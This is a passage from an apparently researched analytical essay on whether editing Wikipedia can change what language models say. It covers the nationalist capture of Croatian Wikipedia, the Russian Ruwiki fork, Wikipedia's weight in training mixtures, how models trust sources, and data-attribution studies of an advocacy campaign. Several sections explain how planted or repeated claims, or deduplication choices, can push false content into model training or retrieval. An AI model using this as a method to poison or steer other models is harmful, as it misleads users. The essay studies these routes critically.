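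The group agreed its positions in private and presented them as the community's decisions. Its members used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections. The edition had no written procedure for removing an administrator and no adopted policy on blocking users, so opponents had no rule to appeal to. One administrator blocked an editor who had complained about far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted additions about LGBT subjects, supposedly because of faults in language or style. Many editors left, which made the group's majority more secure.

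One example is the treatment of Jasenovac, a Second World War camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English article accurately called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp", as did the German, French and Spanish ones. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower figures of known deniers.

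Capture of the edition is the remaining explanation for that wording. Different sources can't explain it, because several Croatian historians considered the edition unreliable due to its nationalist bias. Different rules can't explain it either, because the neutral point of view policy doesn't support treating deniers and historians as equals. Neglect is ruled out because administrators were watching for changes and punishing critics.

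The capture continued long after people noticed it. In 2013, Croatia's education minister warned pupils and students not to use the edition. Volunteers documented the abuse in several public requests for comment, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight reported how the edition had made a concentration camp "disappear". The Insider credits a 2021 investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation with removing administrators. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill give a more convincing account, in which volunteers did most of the work of ending the capture and many of the administrators had lost their positions by 2020. The Foundation's 2021 report was a retrospective.

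By then, dozens of monthly snapshots would have included the false description of Jasenovac. The edition also recovered slowly. Its new administrators had added basic rules on their own conduct by July 2022, but a blocking policy was still a proposal in October.

### The conditions for capture

The Foundation's report partly blamed the takeover on the decision to create separate national editions for what many linguists treat as variants of one language. But the Serbian and Bosnian editions came from the same decision, and neither suffered a comparable takeover. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill propose that capture becomes likely when an edition is a valuable target, its leadership is closed to newcomers, and it relies on personal relationships instead of formal rules.

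| Edition | Articles | Active editors a month | Valuable target? | Open leadership? | Formal rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | Yes | No | No |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | Less so | – | – |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | Less so | – | – |

An edition is a valuable target if it has many readers who care about a national story. The Bosnian edition had too few readers. The Serbo-Croatian edition had plenty of articles, but one editor said that nobody calls the language by that name or would look for it. That edition attracted people who were tired of nationalist arguments elsewhere.

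The Serbian edition was about as attractive a target for takeover as the Croatian one, but its founders shared power early. One of them recalled that anyone who stayed and edited became an administrator after a month and a bureaucrat after two. In practice, this brought in people with opposing politics, and no faction could take over. The edition also had written rules for removing administrators. Voters in administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made sockpuppets less useful. A local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, attracted outside attention that would have made a takeover harder to hide.

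The explanation is plausible, but two editions are too few to show which condition mattered most. The Serbian edition had both open leadership and formal rules, while the Croatian edition had neither. Serbian also has more native speakers, about 7.3 million against 4.9 million. None of the three researchers speaks the languages fluently, and two former administrators who reportedly played key roles in the capture didn't reply to them. Nationalism also appeared in the Serbian edition, where an early version of the article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings.

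Other editions have had similar trouble. Editors accused the Azerbaijani edition's administrators of abusing blocks, using sockpuppets and making decisions on WhatsApp, and linked this to revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. That complaint ended in 2019, when one administrator was removed. Émigrés who wanted independence from Russia ran the Chechen edition until the Foundation replaced its administrators in 2013. In September 2021 the Foundation blocked seven pro-government editors on the much larger Chinese edition and took away the powers of 12 administrators.

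These cases support premise 2, that small groups can steer Wikipedia's process, much more strongly for small and medium-sized editions than for the English one. A steward told Kharazian, Starbird and Hill that private groups pose little risk on mature editions, because their existing power structures are hard to subvert.

### The Russian fork

Wikipedia's licence lets people who can't control an edition copy it and edit the copy, which is called a fork. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a fork of Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors altered the copy to comply with Russian law.

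Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared 1,925,452 pages. They looked for the fork's latest version of each page in the revision history of the original on Russian Wikipedia. If it was there, the fork's editors had not changed the page. If it wasn't, the researchers found the last version the two sites shared and listed every difference since then.

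The fork's editors had changed 33,664 pages, or 1.75%, and another 0.92% were missing or had limited access. The changed pages accounted for about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, so the editors had concentrated on widely read articles. Pages with altered wording accounted for 9.6% of views, and the other changed pages differed only in things like formatting, references or images. Among articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine, the editors had changed 77.5%.

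Trokhymovych and colleagues classified the changes by having a language model summarise each one, then grouping similar summaries. About 24% of the classified changes concerned territory, such as replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11% altered terms for the war, for example by removing "invasion", and 8% cut or softened details of sanctions. Many of the others were routine, such as adding age warnings or legal labels for medicines. The percentages are approximate because the researchers also used the model to assess how well the changes fitted their groups. The study left out articles that the fork's editors had written from scratch.

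The fork's editors also made 53.24% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40.06% on Russian Wikipedia, and did very little at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many were paid staff, but acknowledge that Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may be spread over more time zones. Those hours are also only a loose match for office hours, because they are 11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow, so the quiet weekends are better evidence of paid work.

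A fork leaves the original intact, so Russian speakers could still read Russian Wikipedia's account of the invasion of Ukraine after Ruwiki's editors had rewritten their copy. A fork's editors don't need to persuade the original community, but they do need to attract readers. In a captured edition, however, the rewritten article replaces the original under Wikipedia's name, and readers who know no other language have no other edition to consult.

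Both captured editions and forks can end up in training data. Developers get a captured edition when they download Wikipedia's official snapshots. They can pick up a fork through a general web crawl or choose to include it, and Medeyko has announced a plan to train language models on Ruwiki. Removing duplicate pages might make the problem worse. More than 97% of the fork's pages were unaltered copies, so a filter that deletes only exact duplicates could discard most of those and keep the altered ones.

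### Editions full of machine translation

Neglect in the smallest editions often means that nobody checks machine translations. Someone who barely speaks a language can machine-translate an English article and publish the result, and there may be no fluent editor to correct it.

Such articles can contain invented facts as well as bad grammar. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. The translations had introduced new errors. Editors noticed them, but would be less likely to in an edition with a dozen active volunteers.

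Wikipedia may make up much of a model's training data for a language with few other texts online. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, has warned that models for these languages will reproduce the faults of badly run editions. If someone then uses such a model to translate more articles, its mistakes become training data again.

Machine translation isn't always harmful, however, and the danger is greatest where nobody can check the result. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes translating high-quality English web pages, sentence by sentence, to create training text in other languages. The researchers expected useful patterns to survive imperfect translation. Across more than 100 Wikipedia editions, better translation software has also led to many more new articles without a measured loss of quality, though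 the best-resourced communities gained most.

Translation can also hide errors by making editions agree. If volunteers translate the English dam article into 20 languages while it says "a month", a model may be trained on 21 editions that repeat the claim, all relying on one newspaper feature. Correcting the English article won't correct the others. This makes comparing editions a less reliable way for developers to check training data.

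ADL has proposed showing readers translated English articles instead of some language editions' own articles, according to The Insider. That would bypass a captured edition, but it would also spread the judgments of English Wikipedia's editors, whom ADL accuses of bias.

### What models do when accounts conflict

Models often give different answers to the same question in different languages. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. They sent each of 1,380 prompts to every model five times and analysed 75,896 answers.

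When asked who invented the radio, the models named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% of answers in other languages. They named Bi Sheng as a pioneer of movable type in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% of answers in other languages. They named famous English-speaking inventors, such as the Wright brothers, almost every time in every language.

Across all the disputes, asking in the language associated with a claimant multiplied the odds that a model would mention that claimant by 1.80. For someone whom models would otherwise name half the time, that raises the chance to about 64%. The language usually changed which claimants an answer mentioned rather than who got the credit, as only 4.6% of answers presented a single claimant as settled fact.

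There is only weak evidence that differences between Wikipedia editions explain why models answer differently in different languages. Guey and colleagues measured the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. Controlling for article length reduced the odds ratio in that analysis only from 1.59 to 1.50. Length is a crude measure, since a short article can call Popov the inventor of radio in its first sentence and a long one can dismiss the claim. But models also learn from each language's schoolbooks, newspapers and forums, and these may matter more.

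The same problem affects research on national history. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compared the most common answer in each language with the consensus across models and languages. Answers in all languages agreed almost perfectly about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. On a statement about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, agreement for Russian was only 0.15, where 1 is complete agreement. Hungarian scored 0.38 on the population history of Transylvania, a region Hungary once ruled. The paper attributes these gaps to national narratives in the training data. This is plausible, but the answers alone can't prove it.

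Models can also give inconsistent answers across languages when no national interest is obviously at stake. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered each factual question many times in several languages. The mix of answers varied systematically by language. A difference between a model's Croatian and English answers therefore doesn't by itself show that someone manipulated an article.

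A developer's choices can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. One concerned the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. A Korean model consistently favoured Korea's position, even when the question was in another language. The other models did not strongly or consistently favour any side when they had to choose one.

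The effect is much clearer with retrieval, because researchers know exactly which texts the model is given. In *Where's Waldo?* (2026), Ki, Zhang and colleagues built about 12,000 questions from facts in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions that were missing from the English one. They gave eight models both the English article and the one from the other edition, and asked the same question in each language. To rule out answers from memory, they used only questions about facts newer than the model's training data that the model answered incorrectly without the articles.

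When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five closed models did about equally well in either language. The three smaller open models were 12 to 18 percentage points more likely to find it when the question was in the language of the article that contained it.

The researchers then inserted a contradictory version of each fact, such as a different date or name, into the English article. Now every model favoured the article in the language of the question. On average, models gave the non-English article's version 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English.

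The pattern held when Ki and colleagues swapped the two versions. GPT-5.5 gave the English article's version in 76.5% of its answers to English questions and 20.4% of its answers to the same questions in other languages. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also reports a clear language bias, consistent across models, in tests that hid contradictory statements in long stretches of unrelated text.

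The contradictions in these experiments were artificial, and a real chatbot might search for more sources. But if a chatbot had retrieved both articles on Jasenovac in 2019, someone asking in English would probably have learned that it was an extermination camp, while someone asking in Croatian might have read that it was a labour camp. The language of the question would probably matter less for Jasenovac than for an event last month, because historians have written about the camp for decades and a model may have been trained on enough of their work to reject the Croatian article's account.

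## How much weight models give to Wikipedia

Premise 3 is that models give Wikipedia's text extra weight. Weight can mean exposure, if developers show a model Wikipedia more often than other text during training. It can mean trust, if a model that finds two sources in conflict favors the one labelled as Wikipedia. It can also mean retrieval, if chatbots look up Wikipedia more often than other sites. One kind of weight can occur without another. For example, a model may never have seen the Varnholt Dam article in training and still fetch it whenever someone asks about the collapse.

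### Upweighting in training

Developers upweight a source by repeating it, or by throwing away more of everything else. The strength of the effect is

upweighting factor = share of training tokens / share of collected tokens

so a source that makes up 1% of the collected text and 3% of the training text has a factor of 3.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes an early version of the Allen Institute's training collection, called it common practice to give extra weight to documents rich in knowledge. It tested a mixture that doubled the amount of text from Wikipedia, Wikibooks (a sister site for textbooks), academic papers and Project Gutenberg's books. A small model trained on this mixture became better at predicting academic papers, but this does not show that it learned Wikipedia's facts more firmly.

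Wikipedia made up a much larger share of the text used late in training for the institute's next models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 3.7 billion tokens, or about 0.09% of the pretraining text. The developers then reused the same text in midtraining, where the total was far smaller, so it made up 7.11% of the 50-billion-token mixture for the 7B model, nearly 80 times its earlier share. They repeated it four times in a 300-billion-token mixture that they used with the 13B model.

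Counting pretraining, a model trained on the longer mixture saw each Wikipedia article about five times. That is the same ratio as in the earlier example of the thousand news stories, where five showings were far too few to outweigh the stories by number alone. But timing may add to Wikipedia's influence. *Olmo 3* cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, which is when OLMo 2 was given a higher concentration of Wikipedia.

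In pretraining Olmo 3 itself, its developers gave Wikipedia almost no extra weight. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.040% of the tokens they collected and 0.042% of the tokens they used, an increase in share by a factor of about 1.07. They used only about two-thirds of the Wikipedia text they had, but they repeated mathematical web pages more than four times on average and allowed up to seven repeats of the ordinary web pages that their quality filter rated highest. A news story in that top group about the dam could have had ten times as much exposure as the Wikipedia article.

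The developers chose these weights by training many tiny models on different mixtures and fitting equations that predicted test results from the mixture. They then picked the mixture with the best predicted average, within limits on repetition. The tests covered subjects such as science, mathematics and code, so Wikipedia's weight reflects its usefulness for those tests compared with the alternatives, not a judgment of its reliability.

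The developers also used Wikipedia in midtraining, by having another model write reading-comprehension questions and answers about its passages. This material made up 3% of midtraining, about 70 times the share of plain Wikipedia text in pretraining. If a passage says that the dam's operator knew of the crack "a month" before the collapse, "a month" is the correct answer. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of a single text could make a model repeat a planted claim when asked directly, so these exercises may teach facts as well as reading. But they may mainly teach the model to copy answers from whatever page it is given.

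The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 came from a snapshot of March 2023, more than two years before the model's release, so it includes nothing that editors have written about the Gaza war. Later versions of articles could have entered the training data only through the general web crawl, which ran to the end of 2024.

Two newer open recipes don't list a Wikipedia collection. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 400 billion tokens from two filtered web collections, a code collection and a mathematics collection, so any Wikipedia articles must have come from the web collections. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained on four passes through the same 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Any Wikipedia page in that text was used four times, like every other page, so its factor within the collection was 1. The Loopie developers later added broader datasets,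 one of which might have included Wikipedia-based material.

Some developers have chosen to upweight Wikipedia heavily, and others have stopped doing so. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their training mixtures and may well do something different. Among the models with public mixtures, premise 3 was true of OLMo 2's midtraining and is barely true of Olmo 3, unless the exercises count.

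### What the 0.067% figure counts

The 0.067% that Graf and colleagues gave as Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is correct, but it counts the documents that Olmo 3's developers had collected before they chose what to train on. Other ways of counting give quite different answers:

| What is counted | Wikipedia and Wikibooks |
|---|---|
| Share of documents collected | 0.067% |
| Share of tokens collected | 0.040% |
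| Share of distinct documents used in pretraining | 0.11% |
| Share of tokens used in pretraining | 0.042% |
| Average showings of each token in pretraining | 0.68 |
| Share of midtraining tokens in exercises based on Wikipedia | 3% |

Wikipedia's share is smaller by token than by document because its articles are short. They average about 550 tokens in this collection, while academic papers average about 9,600. Wikipedia's share of documents is higher in the training mixture than in the collection because the developers discarded most of the web pages but kept nearly two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles.

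For a disputed article, such as one about a dam, how many times it appears in training matters more than Wikipedia's share of the training data. Doubling the rest of the data would roughly halve that share, but if the new text were all computer code, it would add no competing account of the dam.

### Copies on other sites

These figures also leave out Wikipedia text on other websites, because the developers counted documents by the collection they came from. Many sites republish whole articles. Nobody has measured how much of this text remains in a training mixture, but the *Olmo 3* paper describes how its developers removed copies from the web pages.

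They first deleted exact duplicates, which were 67% of the pages. They then removed near-identical pages, such as the same article on several sites with different headers, which were 23% of the remainder. Finally, they cut the extra copies of any repeated passage of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words.

Deduplication would probably leave only one copy of the dam article, either the original or a mirror. A single sentence quoted in a blog post is too short to be caught, so it could appear many times. The process could also keep the wrong version, because the developers kept the page with the latest crawl date from each group of near-identical pages, and that page doesn't necessarily have the latest text. Suppose a mirror copied the dam article on 1 March, when it still had the false "a month". The crawler visits the corrected Wikipedia page on 10 March and the mirror on 20 March.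 The pages differ by only a word or two, so the developers would keep the mirror's false version and delete the corrected one.

The OPEN-1B recipe combines its two web collections without removing pages that are in both, so a Wikipedia page could appear twice even though the developers never repeated a collection.

### Whether models trust some sources more

If a model gives extra weight to claims from Wikipedia, the amount of Wikipedia text in its training data matters less. Researchers usually test for this by putting conflicting documents in the prompt and changing their source labels.

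Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this with 13 open models from four families. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair agreed except on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The researchers first asked without naming any source, then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. Their measure was

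source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

where A is one of the two answers. If a model gives "a month" a probability of 50% when the tables have no labels, and 65% when a government agency supports it against a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever answer comes first or second.

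Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition was enough to reverse the ranking. When the prompt contained the social media user's table twice and the government's once, every model favoured the social media user, an average shift of about 30 points. Whether the second copy came from the same user or another one made little difference. But when one table named two users as its sources, the average shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government. Repeating the text therefore affected the models much more than increasing the number of sources. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but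 usually not enough.

If that carries over to real chatbots, copies of Wikipedia could matter more in retrieval than in training. A search that returned the dam article, a mirror of it and one engineering agency's report would show the model "a month" twice and "a day" once. The experiment was deliberately artificial, though. It used open models of modest size, which had to pick an answer without reasoning first. The facts and sources were invented, and none of the sources was an encyclopedia.

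An earlier test, *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), does include Wikipedia by name. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of several real sources, and labelled each with a matching web address. They then gave models two documents that contradicted each other on a number, and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often each model failed to give the more trustworthy source's answer when the other document imitated Reddit, a discussion site.

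| Model | Wikipedia against Reddit | Britannica against Reddit | New York Times against Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.5% | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 27.7% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| o3 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |

A model that ignored the labels and guessed would fail about half the time, so all five gave Wikipedia some credit. But they didn't consistently give it more credit than they gave the other reputable sources. Llama did best when the better source was Wikipedia, while Gemini failed more than three times as often with Wikipedia as with Britannica. Some of Gemini's failures were "I don't know" answers, which the researchers counted as wrong.

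The models had more trouble writing summaries. When o3 was given one document from Wikipedia and one from Reddit, the Reddit document's claim influenced its summary 70% of the time. The models could identify the better source when asked, but often didn't act on that judgment. All of these models are now old, and the ones that reasoned before answering did much better on contradictions, so current models probably do better still.

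Neither experiment tested Wikipedia against a good newspaper or a specialist's book, the conflict that matters most for a disputed article. Reddit is a less reliable source than either, so a model that favors Wikipedia over Reddit may not favor it over them.

A model could in principle learn which sources to trust. If one site's claims consistently agreed with the rest of the training text, knowing that a page came from that site would help the model predict other pages, and training would strengthen its reliance on the site. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that developers usually make this difficult. Models train on documents without source labels and seldom see two accounts of the same subject together, so they must distinguish sources mainly by style.

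If they are right, a model may have learned to trust encyclopedic prose in general, which anyone can imitate. This explanation fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that attribution to famous institutions made hardly any difference. Other researchers have trained small models with each document's web address attached, which would give a model a better chance of learning which sites are accurate. Ahdritz and Kleiman thought larger models trained this way might judge sources better, but didn't test it.

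### Where the 47.9% figure comes from

The most repeated statistic about Wikipedia and chatbots is that Wikipedia receives 47.9% of ChatGPT's citations. The number comes from Profound (2025), a company that sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. Profound analysed 680 million citations by ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and the search chatbot Perplexity between August 2024 and June 2025.

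Wikipedia received 7.8% of ChatGPT's citations in that data, and the ten most-cited sites together received 16.3%. Since 7.8 is about 47.9% of 16.3, the famous figure is Wikipedia's share of citations to the top ten sites, and it leaves out the roughly 84% of citations that went elsewhere. Wikipedia received only 0.6% of citations in Google's AI Overviews, and it wasn't among Perplexity's top ten.

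Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (2025) gave Wikipedia's share of ChatGPT's sources as 47.9%, without mentioning that this was a share of the top ten only. *ChatGPT's New Gatekeepers* (2026), a press release from the communications firm 5W, repeated the figure but did describe it as a top-ten share.

### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia now

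Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* (2026), the newest measurement, gives a far lower figure. It counted 7.6 billion citations by five AI services from May 2025 to August 2026. Wikipedia received 0.39% of them overall and 0.22% in July 2026, the last full month. The decline came from OpenAI's services, where Wikipedia's share of citations fell from 5.32% to 0.29%. Its share in the other four stayed between about 0.1% and 0.5% throughout.

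Limy took its data from 977 accounts on its own tracking service, and 58% of the citations came from commercial prompts. Commercial questions, such as how insurance policies compare, give a model little reason to cite an encyclopedia. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter, since 64% of the ChatGPT citations in its dataset went to brands' own websites. But commercial questions can't fully explain Limy's low figure, because Wikipedia's share was only about 0.35% on informational prompts in July 2026.

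Profound also studied about 730,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained citations, all from American users between October and December 2025. Wikipedia received 5% of the citations and appeared in 18% of these conversations. But only about 18% of all conversations involved a web search. If nearly all of those produced citations, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia in roughly 3% of all conversations. In the large majority of conversations, ChatGPT didn't search the web, so any influence from Wikipedia had to come through training.

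Academic researchers have asked questions better suited to an encyclopedia. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was the most-cited site, with 15.2% of the citations to the top 25 sites. Those 25 sites received 23.8% of all citations, so Wikipedia's overall share was about 3.6%. Government websites together received more than twice as many citations as Wikipedia.

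| Source of the figure | Period | What it covers | Wikipedia's share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profound | August 2024 – June 2025 | ChatGPT, tracked prompts | 7.8% |
| Profound | October – December 2025 | ChatGPT, real US conversations | 5% |
| Similarweb, quoted by 5W | January – February 2026 | ChatGPT, US | 13.15% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots, public-interest questions | 3.6% |
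| Limy | July 2026 | Five services, mostly commercial prompts | 0.22% |

These figures don't form a trend, because each covers different questions and services. The Similarweb number is the least certain, as it comes from a press release about another company's data. But Limy's own series shows a steep fall on the same accounts, from 1.46% in August 2025 to 0.22% in July 2026. The share roughly halved between March and April 2026, from 0.52% to 0.27%. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within weeks in August 2026, though the company that measured it couldn't rule out a fault in its data collection. If such drops are real, a chatbot's developer can quickly reduce a site's influence on answers, whatever the site's editors do.

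For anyone trying to steer a disputed article, how often a chatbot uses Wikipedia for questions about that subject matters more than the average over all questions. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this, using 11,000 real questions that people typed into Google around 2018. GPT-4o-mini with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of them, ranging from 35% in business to 74% in music. Google's AI Overviews cited it for 28%.

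Huang and colleagues also examined how much of each answer came from each source. They split the answers into single facts and used a classifier to estimate how well each cited page supported each fact. Wikipedia pages scored 2.6 percentage points above the average source in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 5.4 points above it in Google's. Part of this gap may come from the method, which favours long pages because they contain more passages that could match a fact.

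GPT-4o-mini also sounded surer when it searched, using 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", than when it answered from memory. The researchers didn't check how tentative the sources themselves were, so this doesn't show that chatbots drop Wikipedia's caveats. But it is a reason to check whether they keep the caveat in a sentence like "accounts differ on when the operator learned of the crack".

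Retrieval therefore gives premise 3 its best support, but only for some questions. A chatbot that searches for a historical event is quite likely to cite Wikipedia, usually with a few other sources, but it may hardly ever do so when someone is choosing software. The 49% may also be too high for today's chatbots, because the 2018 questions favour settled subjects and the test used an older model.

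### Grokipedia and AI-written text

Chatbots can also cite an encyclopedia that a model wrote. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia, the AI-written rival to Wikipedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the newspaper's tests. The newspaper chose the questions, so the tests can't show how common this is in ordinary use. Grokipedia has no community of volunteers who decide its text by consensus, so its readers lack the protection of the disputes and rulings that shape a Wikipedia article. If models do judge sources mainly by style, they could give an imitation encyclopedia much of the credit that Wikipedia has earned.

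AI-written text is common among the sources chatbots cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on the pages chatbots cited in their audit, and it flagged about 16% as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true share may be higher, since the detector missed about three in ten articles in a sample from sites known for publishing AI text.

Some of this text ends up in Wikipedia, where later models may learn from it. An editor can paste in a paragraph that a chatbot wrote, or cite an AI-written page without realising what it is. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated the amount from changes in vocabulary. They had GPT-4o-mini revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and noted which words became more common, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They then looked for the same changes in the English edition's articles between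 2018 and January 2025. For a single word, the estimate amounts to

AI influence = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (expected frequency × r)

where r is the proportional increase that the model's revision causes. Suppose a word should appear 100 times per million words, and revision by a model raises that by half, so r is 0.5. If it now appears 100.5 times, the estimated influence is 0.5 / 50, or 1%. The researchers combined many words in this way and subtracted the trend from the years before ChatGPT.

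The result was about 1% in some subject categories. This means the vocabulary had shifted as much as it would if a model had revised 1% of the text, not that models wrote 1% of the articles. The estimate depends on which words are chosen. It would be too high if people had started using words that chatbots use often, and too low if editors removed those words from AI text before saving it. It is also almost two years old, and chatbots have many more users now.

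In March 2026, the English Wikipedia barred editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with limited exceptions for copy-editing their own writing and for translation. The rule gives volunteers clear grounds for removing AI-generated text, but they still have to recognise it, and careful editing can remove the usual signs. The rule doesn't apply to other language editions, including the small ones that already struggle with unchecked machine translation.

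## Whether edits change what models say

Premise 4 is that a change to an article changes models' answers. The experiments on planted falsehoods used documents that researchers had written in bulk, whereas most Wikipedia edits add a few sentences to one article. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied a real campaign instead. Its measurements are useful, but they don't support its conclusion that a small group of volunteers had already shaped how the leading chatbots handle animal welfare.

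### The campaign and the questions

The volunteers call themselves the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. The study covers 125 of their edits on 115 pages, including pages about fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. One passage describes a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, then an animal-welfare organisation's complaint that progress has been slow. According to the paper, the edits follow Wikipedia's policies and have survived other editors' review.

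Brazilek and colleagues used data attribution to trace the edits' influence. Data attribution is a family of methods that estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's output, based on how training adjusts the model's parameters. Retraining the model without a document would show its effect more directly, but doing this for thousands of documents would be too expensive.

The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is. They wrote another 90 about other facts concerning the same companies and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has. If the edits affect only what a model has learned about animal welfare, they should score highly on the first set and no higher than other text on the second.

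### Comparing gradients

One of the methods, TrackStar, compares gradients. A text's gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would make the text more probable. If a document and a question call for similar changes, training on the document should also help the model with the question. In simplified form, the score is

similarity = (g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| × |g_q|)

where g_d is the document's gradient and g_q is the question's. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

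Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 72 passages from 31 articles. Half of the passages were about animal welfare and came from the campaign. The researchers paired each with a passage from the same article on another subject, such as the company's history, so the campaign's passages would fill half of the top places by chance. They filled 68% of the top five places on the animal welfare questions. On the other questions they filled 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

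Taking both passages from the same article controls for differences in fame and writing quality, but not for differences in subject. A passage about cage-free eggs will resemble a question about animal welfare more than a passage about store locations does, whoever wrote it. The 68% also means that an average of 3.4 of the top five passages came from the campaign, although most articles supplied only one. So for a question about one supermarket, most of the high-scoring campaign passages must have been about other companies.

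The researchers could have calculated these scores for text the model had never seen, because computing a gradient doesn't require the model to have trained on the text. The paper gives no dates for the edits, and some may be newer than Llama 3.1's training data. The scores estimate how training on a passage would affect the model, but they don't show whether it had learned anything from the live article.

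Passages about store locations and finances didn't come out ahead on questions about stores and revenue, though they should have if the method picks out relevant text. The questions may not have matched the passages well, or the method may not be very sensitive with text this short.

### Estimating the effect of removing a document

MAGIC, the second method, estimates how a model would have done on a question if one document had been missing from its training:

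influence = loss without the document − loss with the document

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A positive influence means that the document helped the model predict the text. MAGIC estimates each document's influence by recording every step of a single training run and working backwards through the steps, so it doesn't have to retrain the model for every document.

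This requires a fairly small training run. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, an even smaller model, on 236 passages, showing it each passage once. The campaign had written 118 of them, and the other 118 were random excerpts from WikiText-103, a standard research collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers ran the training five times, with the passages in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential passages on the animal welfare questions all came from the campaign. On the other questions, four to six of the ten did.

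The researchers also checked MAGIC's estimates against the effect of leaving out groups of passages. In each of ten checks, MAGIC ranked five groups in the right order. The paper gives a p-value below 10⁻²³ for each check, which can't be right, since a random ranking of five groups would be correct one time in 120. But ten perfect rankings are still good evidence that the method worked on this small training run.

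The estimates are therefore probably accurate, but the comparison is much too easy, because a random piece of Wikipedia might be about a warship or a pop song. An egg producers' leaflet defending cages would probably also have done better than random passages on questions about animal welfare. Repeating the run in five different orders doesn't fix this, because the other passages were off-topic every time.

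The differences among the campaign's own passages are more informative, since all of them concern animal welfare. The most influential ones had concrete, dated details. The passage about the restaurant group's eggs was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and one about a supermarket's promise to go cage-free by 2027 was in at least three. Scorecard ratings and short statements of politicians' positions had less influence. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that clear, direct statements worked better than vague ones. However, many of the questions were about company policies, which would also favour passages describing those policies.

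### Training on the edits

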